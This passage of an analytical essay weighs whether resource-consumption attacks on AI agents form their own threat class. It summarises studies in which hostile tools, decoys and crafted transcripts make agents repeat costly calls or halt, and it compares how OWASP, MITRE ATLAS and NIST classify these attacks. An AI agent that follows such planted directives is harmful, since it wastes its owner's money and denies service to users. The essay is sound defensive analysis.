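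The best evidence for a separate class comes from attacks that change the condition under which an agent stops, which is how Yu and colleagues describe theirs. Their attack is hard to class as one on the integrity of the agent's decisions, because integrity normally concerns unauthorised changes and every part of this attack is authorised. The customer is allowed to ask for confirmation, the vendor has approved the tool, and the status is true. These parts are harmful only in combination, because of the number of checks the agent then makes.

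There are two good reasons to doubt that this case needs a new category of threat. First, the attack depends on the vendor's flat price as well as on the agent. If the vendor charged by use, the customer would pay for the extra checks. Second, the vendor could have found the problem before approving the tool. The study's automatic review ran each tool only when no updates were outstanding, and it checked the tool and the request separately. Running them together while updates continued would have exposed the repeated calls. The case shows that checking single components is not enough, but careful testing and a different contract might deal with it.

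The halted robot presents the opposite problem. Steinberg and Gal classify their attack as an availability attack because the attacker wants neither a dangerous action nor private data. They compare its place among availability attacks to that of prompt injection among integrity attacks. They also suggest that the exhausted resource is the robot's "willingness to continue acting". This stretches the word "resource" too far. Nothing runs out, so metering has no effect, and the robot could resume at once if its model received a different transcript.

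A single class of "availability and cost" would group harms that need different evidence and different defences. The robot loses service with no extra consumption, the hostile currency converter causes extra consumption with no loss of service to its user, and computation can be stolen even when total consumption is normal. A narrower class would be easier to justify. It would cover attacks that increase the work done for an authorised task, where the owner can limit the loss by counting that work. This includes the decoys, hostile tools, padded results and unfinished status checks, but excludes the robot and the stolen login.

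### How the catalogues classify it

Security organisations publish catalogues of threats so that companies can describe incidents and choose defences in the same terms. The catalogues classify resource consumption differently, mainly because they sort threats by different properties.

OWASP's 2025 entry defines unbounded consumption as a weakness in an application that lets users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", which means making a model run too often or for too long. The entry covers loss of service, slower service, financial loss and theft of the model. An attacker can steal a model by sending it many questions and training a copy on the answers, so limiting use also helps prevent theft. The entry also includes side-channel attacks, which extract information about a model from indirect signs, and recommends watermarks that reveal unauthorised use of a model's output.

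Grouping threats by a missing control makes resource consumption a class with its own entry. It also makes the class very broad, since it includes model theft, which is an attack on confidentiality. The definition fits the malicious customer in OverServe well and an accidental loop reasonably well. It fits a hostile tool less well, because the agent's user is the victim and asks for nothing excessive. It does not cover a halted robot.

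OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026, with mappings to the catalogues of MITRE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unbounded consumption is now sixth and prompt injection remains first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place and that the entry now centres on attacks that drain reasoning models and on cost asymmetry, where the victim pays far more than the attacker. The entry is therefore closer to the experiments with decoys and hostile tools, in which a few sentences of text can make a model use thousands of tokens.

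The higher rank isn't evidence that such attacks have become common. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), security executive Michael Bargury says this is the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Because the ranking still includes expert opinion, it measures concern as well as frequency. Bargury singles out excessive agency, now in third place, as the risk on which opinion and the incident data agree most clearly. That entry covers agents with too much freedom to act, and it fits the DN42 agent, with its unrestricted cloud account, better than unbounded consumption does.

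OWASP also has a list for agentic applications. Its ten entries mostly describe how an agent is compromised or goes wrong, such as agent goal hijack, tool misuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, memory poisoning and cascading failures. None is named after consumption. A hostile skill would probably count as a supply chain vulnerability, an agent that keeps calling an expensive service as tool misuse, and a message that blocks a whole group of agents as a cascading failure. In this scheme, resource consumption is one possible result of several threats.

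MITRE classifies attacks by what the attacker does and why. Its *Cost Harvesting* category covers attempts to raise the cost of a victim's AI services and has three parts. The first is a flood of simple queries. The second, *Resource-Intensive Queries*, uses fewer but more demanding queries, including sponge examples, and may be harder to detect than a flood. In the third, *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002), the attacker gets an agent to make expensive or needless tool calls, or to keep delegating tasks to itself. One example is a directive to search the internet for information the agent already has locally.

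*Agentic Resource Consumption* gives attacks on agents their own category, so an analyst can record it as what the attacker achieved and list prompt injection separately as the way in. But the definition assumes that an attacker coerces the agent with directives, so it fits a padded search result poorly and a truthful status report hardly at all. It also excludes accidents, because they involve no adversary.

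According to MITRE's parent entry, cost attacks can also delay or block legitimate users, so the entry doesn't strictly separate cost from availability. A third-party copy of the catalogue, insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, lists the technique under "Impact", the stage at which an attacker does damage, and rates it "feasible", which it defines as theoretically possible but not publicly demonstrated. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on real agent software, so that description is out of date if laboratory work counts, but it is consistent with the lack of a confirmed criminal case.

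NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attacks on generative AI by whether the attacker aims to break availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. This puts resource consumption under availability, with other attacks that stop people from using a system. Prompt injection is a method that can serve any of the four aims. The halted robot fits easily under availability, but denial of wallet fits less well, because the service may keep answering every user on time while its owner pays too much.

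| Catalogue | Sorts mainly by | Where a costly hostile tool belongs | Separate class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists for language models | Weakness in the application | Unbounded consumption | Yes, but with model theft |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | How the agent is compromised or fails | Tool misuse or supply chain | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's technique and purpose | *Agentic Resource Consumption* | Yes, as a kind of cost attack |
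| NIST's taxonomy | The attacker's objective | Availability | No, part of a classic aim |

The choice of label matters in practice when a company allows only one per incident. Suppose a hostile tool makes an agent call it 200 times. If the security team labels the incident tool misuse, it will probably remove the tool and inspect the others more carefully, but the host will still have no spending limit. If the team labels it excess consumption, it may add a limit but leave the tool installed, and the tool's publisher could later use it to steal data. Recording both the entry point and the harm, as MITRE's catalogue permits, leads the team to fix both problems.
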